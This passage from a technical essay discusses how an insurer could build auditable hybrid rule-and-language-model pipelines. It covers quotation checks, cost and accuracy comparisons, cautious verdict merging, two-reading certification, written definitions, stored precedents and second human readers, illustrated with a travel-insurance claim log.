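A real quotation may also support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 invented clinical questions from medical guidelines and back each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, according to a model that acted as judge. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the other claims had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the evidence was usually there but Claude had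 quoted too little of it.

A log can therefore record separately whether the quotation exists and whether it supports the answer. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which concerns data about plants and animals, includes an audit of the second question, in which one person labelled 100 quotations as supporting the recorded value, partly supporting it, not supporting it or impossible to judge. For legal citations, the checking prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a page that supports the specific claim from one that only discusses the same area of law.

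Neither check would find the ten days of mild discomfort, because the model never quoted them. The insurer would have to ask the model for the strongest evidence against its answer as well as the evidence for it, and run the same quotation check on both.

### When a model alone did as well

These controls cost money and sometimes reduce accuracy. Handschuh and colleagues report several tests in which a model working alone did as well as their hybrid or better:

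- On a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid, and took a third of the time.
- In simulated interviews of up to 48 questions, a reasoning model that applied the rules itself was right in at least 58 of 60 runs at each length, which was not measurably worse than the hybrid's 60.
- A small open model extracted 60% of values correctly alone but only 45% in the hybrid. It quoted badly, so the strict quotation rule rejected values that were right.

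The hybrid did better on longer tasks. With 96 interview questions, the model alone was right in 31 of 60 runs, while the hybrid made no mistakes. In a collection of 100 agreements, the model alone failed on all six questions that asked for a complete list. The hybrid answered all ten of its questions correctly, but extracting the facts cost 43.6 cents, compared with 1.2 cents per question for the model alone. If querying the rules afterwards costs almost nothing, the extraction pays for itself after about 37 questions.

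A test on telephone triage is a better argument for keeping detailed records. On 14 simulated callers, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in only 243. The researchers read the hybrid's stored verdicts and reasons, traced all its errors to one cause, and corrected it in one place. The hybrid was then right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 on new callers. The corrected hybrid was no more accurate than the model alone, but its developers could find and repair a fault that they could not have explained from the final outcomes.

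Most of these tests used invented cases and one family of models, and a stronger model would probably handle longer interviews. The insurer needs a hybrid because it has to explain its refusals. The travel rule has only four conditions, so its length doesn't justify one.

### Letting the stricter verdict win

The Fail-Safe Union pattern combines several checks when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The example is a payment desk with three possible outcomes, from least to most cautious: release, hold and block.

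Rules check a payment's amount and the recipient's account. A model reads the stated purpose, which might be "Urgent: transfer today, the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". Each check produces a verdict, and the system applies the most cautious one. If the model fails to answer or gives an unusable reply, the system treats that as "hold". The log records which check decided the outcome, so a clerk can see what stopped the payment.

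Handschuh and colleagues took their figures from a hackathon entry and did not rerun the tests. Of 300 synthetic invoices that should not have been paid, a small model alone paid 178, code checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination also held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. An earlier blind test, run before the developers added further checks, is probably a better guide. In that test, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices, compared with 337 for the model alone and 174 for code checks alone.

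The insurer can't simply copy this ordering, because a wrongful refusal can leave a traveller with a hospital bill. It could instead make referral to a claims handler the cautious outcome. Either the rules or the model could then send a claim to a handler, but neither could refuse it alone. Each added check would also raise some false alarms, which would increase the handlers' workload.

### Two readings that must agree

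In *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the text into facts twice, sampling separately each time, and a solver derives an answer from each set. The system certifies a result only if the two answers agree, and otherwise abstains.

In one example from Chinese contract law, Chen and Zhou sign a form agreeing to conclude a full service contract within thirty days. Chen then refuses without cause. Both readings produce the same four facts, including the promise to conclude a contract and Chen's refusal. The solver derives from these facts that the form was a preliminary contract, that Chen broke it and that Zhou may claim damages.

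The model may state only basic facts, not conclusions that the rules are supposed to derive. For example, it can't insert "Zhou may claim damages" as a fact. In an offline test, this restriction blocked all 120 attempts to insert a conclusion. The restriction would not block "the illness was sudden", because that is one of the basic facts in the travel rule.

The first three pairs of rows below compare one reading with two. For the contract questions, a model also rechecked each relevant fact against the document, and the last two pairs show what the recheck added.

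| Task and model | Requirement | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions, K3 | One reading | 237 | 2 | 1 | 0.8% |
| | Two agree | 233 | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| Medical calculations, Seed 2.0 Lite | One reading | 866 | 103 | 131 | 10.6% |
| | Two agree | 797 | 61 | 242 | 7.1% |
| Medical calculations, DeepSeek | One reading | 824 | 88 | 188 | 9.6% |
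| | Two agree | 698 | 35 | 367 | 4.8% |
| Contract questions, Seed 2.0 Lite | Two agree | 858 | 128 | 51 | 13.0% |
| | Two agree, plus recheck | 844 | 120 | 73 | 12.4% |
| Contract questions, DeepSeek | Two agree | 1,533 | 252 | 306 | 14.1% |
| | Two agree, plus recheck | 1,482 | 189 | 420 | 11.3% |

Requiring agreement reduced the error rate, mostly because it led to fewer answers. On medical calculations, DeepSeek gave 53 fewer wrong answers and 126 fewer correct ones. On the legal questions, the second reading avoided two errors, left six more questions unanswered and doubled the running time. Even with no errors in 233 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.3%.

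Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unanswered case does. Li and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek's recheck is worthwhile, before computing costs, if a wrong answer is at least 1.81 times as harmful as no answer. That seems likely for a refused medical claim, as long as a person handles the unanswered cases promptly.

A model alone can get more answers right than one whose answers must be certified. DeepSeek got 85.5% of all the medical calculations right when it had the formulas and no certification, compared with 63.5% when two readings had to agree. Li and colleagues also tried sending the unanswered cases back to the same model without certification. Correct answers rose from 698 to 994, but wrong ones rose from 35 to 106. An insurer that did this would have to label those answers in the log, or a reader could mistake them for certified ones.

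### Why two readings can share a mistake

Li and colleagues divide a model's errors into two kinds. A slip varies from one reading to the next, while a bias is the same every time. If β is the share of cases in which a model always makes the same mistake, and σ is its chance of a slip in the others, then for a yes-or-no question

probability that both readings are wrong = β + (1 − β)σ²

Suppose β is 8% and σ is 5%. One reading is wrong 12.6% of the time, and two readings agree on a wrong answer 8.2% of the time. More readings can't bring the second figure below 8%, because they don't remove the bias.

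The bias need not come from the model, because both readings start from the same selected evidence and the same question.

Checking whether two readings agree can miss most errors, as an earlier version of the legal test shows. That version still allowed the model to state conclusions as facts, and at least one reading was wrong in 11 of the 237 pairs with two usable answers. Both readings were wrong in nine of those pairs, so comparing them would have exposed errors in only two. After Li and colleagues restricted the vocabulary, no pair had two wrong readings, so changing the question had removed errors that repeating it could not.

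As the tests of model panels showed, a different model often makes the same mistakes, and even a different type of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models tended to make the same errors as language models. Its possible explanations include literal reading and unwritten conventions. People seem to be more independent. In Kohli's tests, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

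### Written definitions and decided cases

Courts have long dealt with vague words by defining them, following earlier decisions, and letting a second court review the first one's rulings. An insurer can adapt these methods on a small scale. In Davis's terms, definitions and precedents structure discretion, while a second reader and a responsible owner check it.

A written definition comes first, because readers can't apply a convention that nobody has stated. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025), the model receives an interpretation of a vague legal term before it decides whether the facts fit. The insurer's could be:

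> An illness is sudden if the symptoms that required treatment developed within 48 hours. Earlier symptoms count only if they would have led a reasonable person to see a doctor.

The second sentence borrows its test from the exception to Exclusion 7, so the two clauses now treat mild symptoms alike. Judging from von Cossel's experience, writing such guidance takes hours rather than weeks, though somebody must also keep it up to date. But this definition moves part of the judgment from "sudden" to "reasonable person". *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that lawmakers use such words deliberately and that nobody can break them down into well-defined factors. Interpretive instructions were similarly limited in He and colleagues' tests, reducing disagreement but not ending it.

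The insurer should also record the meaning it rejected, "unexpected". If the log also records the answer under that meaning, a reviewer can see whether the insurer's choice of meaning decided the claim. Getting this second answer takes one more model call per condition.

A store of decided borderline cases can settle some of what the definition leaves open. Suppose the insurer has decided that an illness was sudden despite ten days of mild discomfort. A later claimant with five days of mild discomfort and otherwise the same facts has a stronger case and should get the same answer. The earlier decision doesn't settle the case of a claimant with ten days of serious pain, so that case needs a new decision. *Closing the Loop* (2026) draws on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent, in which each decision narrows the range of cases where either answer is allowed.

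Stored cases can conflict. If another handler has decided that six days of mild discomfort ruled out a sudden illness, a claim with eight days is stronger than the first case and weaker than the second, so the first requires "true" and the second "false". *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) addresses this problem for courts by taking account of when each case was decided and which court decided it. An insurer could similarly let the decision made later, or by someone more senior, prevail.

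A model given the stored cases may not follow them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend past cases to a new one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports, for example, that when the past cases had no recorded outcome, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. The insurer should therefore store each outcome with its reason and let software compare facts such as the number of days. The model or a person would still have to judge whether the discomfort was mild.

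The main drawback is the work of building the collection. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) relies on legal sources instead of precedent because precedent would require an extensive database of decided cases. A small collection limited to disputed conditions would take less work to build, but it would give no guidance on an illness unlike any it contains.

### Second readers and owners

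A second reader should judge the condition from the whole file, without seeing the model's answer. Checking every claim this way would take a long time. In the earlier example, suddenness was pivotal in 80% of claims, so limiting the second reading to those claims would save only a fifth of the work. At ten minutes each, the remaining 800 readings would take about 133 hours. The insurer could instead check every proposed refusal and a random sample of payments.

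A second reader reveals a disagreement without resolving it, and two handlers with the same training may share a questionable reading, so somebody must have the authority to decide. In *A decision-support system applied to Law*, the software records contradictory results to forward to an expert, who resolves the conflict and updates the rules.

The insurer could give each definition a named owner, who would choose between the readings, give a reason and decide whether the definition needs to change. For the last decision, the owner could use the checklist in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026): a new case can support the existing rule, fill a gap in it, correct it or extend it.

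Owning the definition takes senior staff time, and the owner can become a bottleneck. The owner also works for the insurer and could narrow its cover by editing one sentence. Dated versions make such a change visible, but a traveller who disagrees with the definition still has to go to an ombudsman or a court.

### The travel log, rewritten

The original log gave condition B two lines, a quotation about severe pain and the word "true". With these devices in place, the same claim might produce this record, in which the handler and the owner are fictional:

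| Entry for B, illness was sudden | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Definition used | "Sudden", version 2, in force since 1 January | A. Keller, owner |
| Evidence for | "Severe pain began on the night of 3 May"; quotation found, supports the answer in part | Model; software checked the quotation |
| Evidence against | "Ten days of mild discomfort"; quotation found | Model; software checked the quotation |
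| First reading | True; stored with the date, model version and prompt | Model |
| Rival reading | If "sudden" means "unexpected": false | Model |
| Second reading | False: after ten days, a reasonable person would have seen a doctor | R. Osei, claims handler, without seeing the first reading |
| Disagreement | Both accept the dates; they differ on whether the discomfort called for a doctor | R. Osei, after comparing the readings |
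| Closest decided case | Six days of mild indigestion before an ulcer burst: sudden. Not binding here, because ten days is a weaker case | Case store |
| Effect on the outcome | Pivotal: "false" would mean refusal | Rule engine |
| Related clause | Exclusion 7 depends on the same question about seeing a doctor | Rule engine |
| Final answer | True: the letter calls the discomfort mild and mentions no need for treatment before 3 May | A. Keller |
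| Who can change it | A. Keller; the ombudsman, if the traveller complains | Claims procedure |

The insurer still pays, but an auditor can now see that the payment depended on one person's view of ten days of discomfort. The same view decided whether Exclusion 7 applied, so a mistake would affect two clauses. If Keller had answered "false", the traveller would know which judgment to dispute and could send evidence that the discomfort had been too slight to mention to a doctor.

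Condition D, the excuse for the late notice, needs a similar record because it is also vague and pivotal. Condition A does not need one because ordinary software can compare the dates.

These entries protect the traveller only if the rules use them. Handschuh and colleagues use the term "decorative check" for a check that the system records but never acts on. In this pipeline, the engine should not issue a decision until the owner has settled any disagreement about a pivotal condition.
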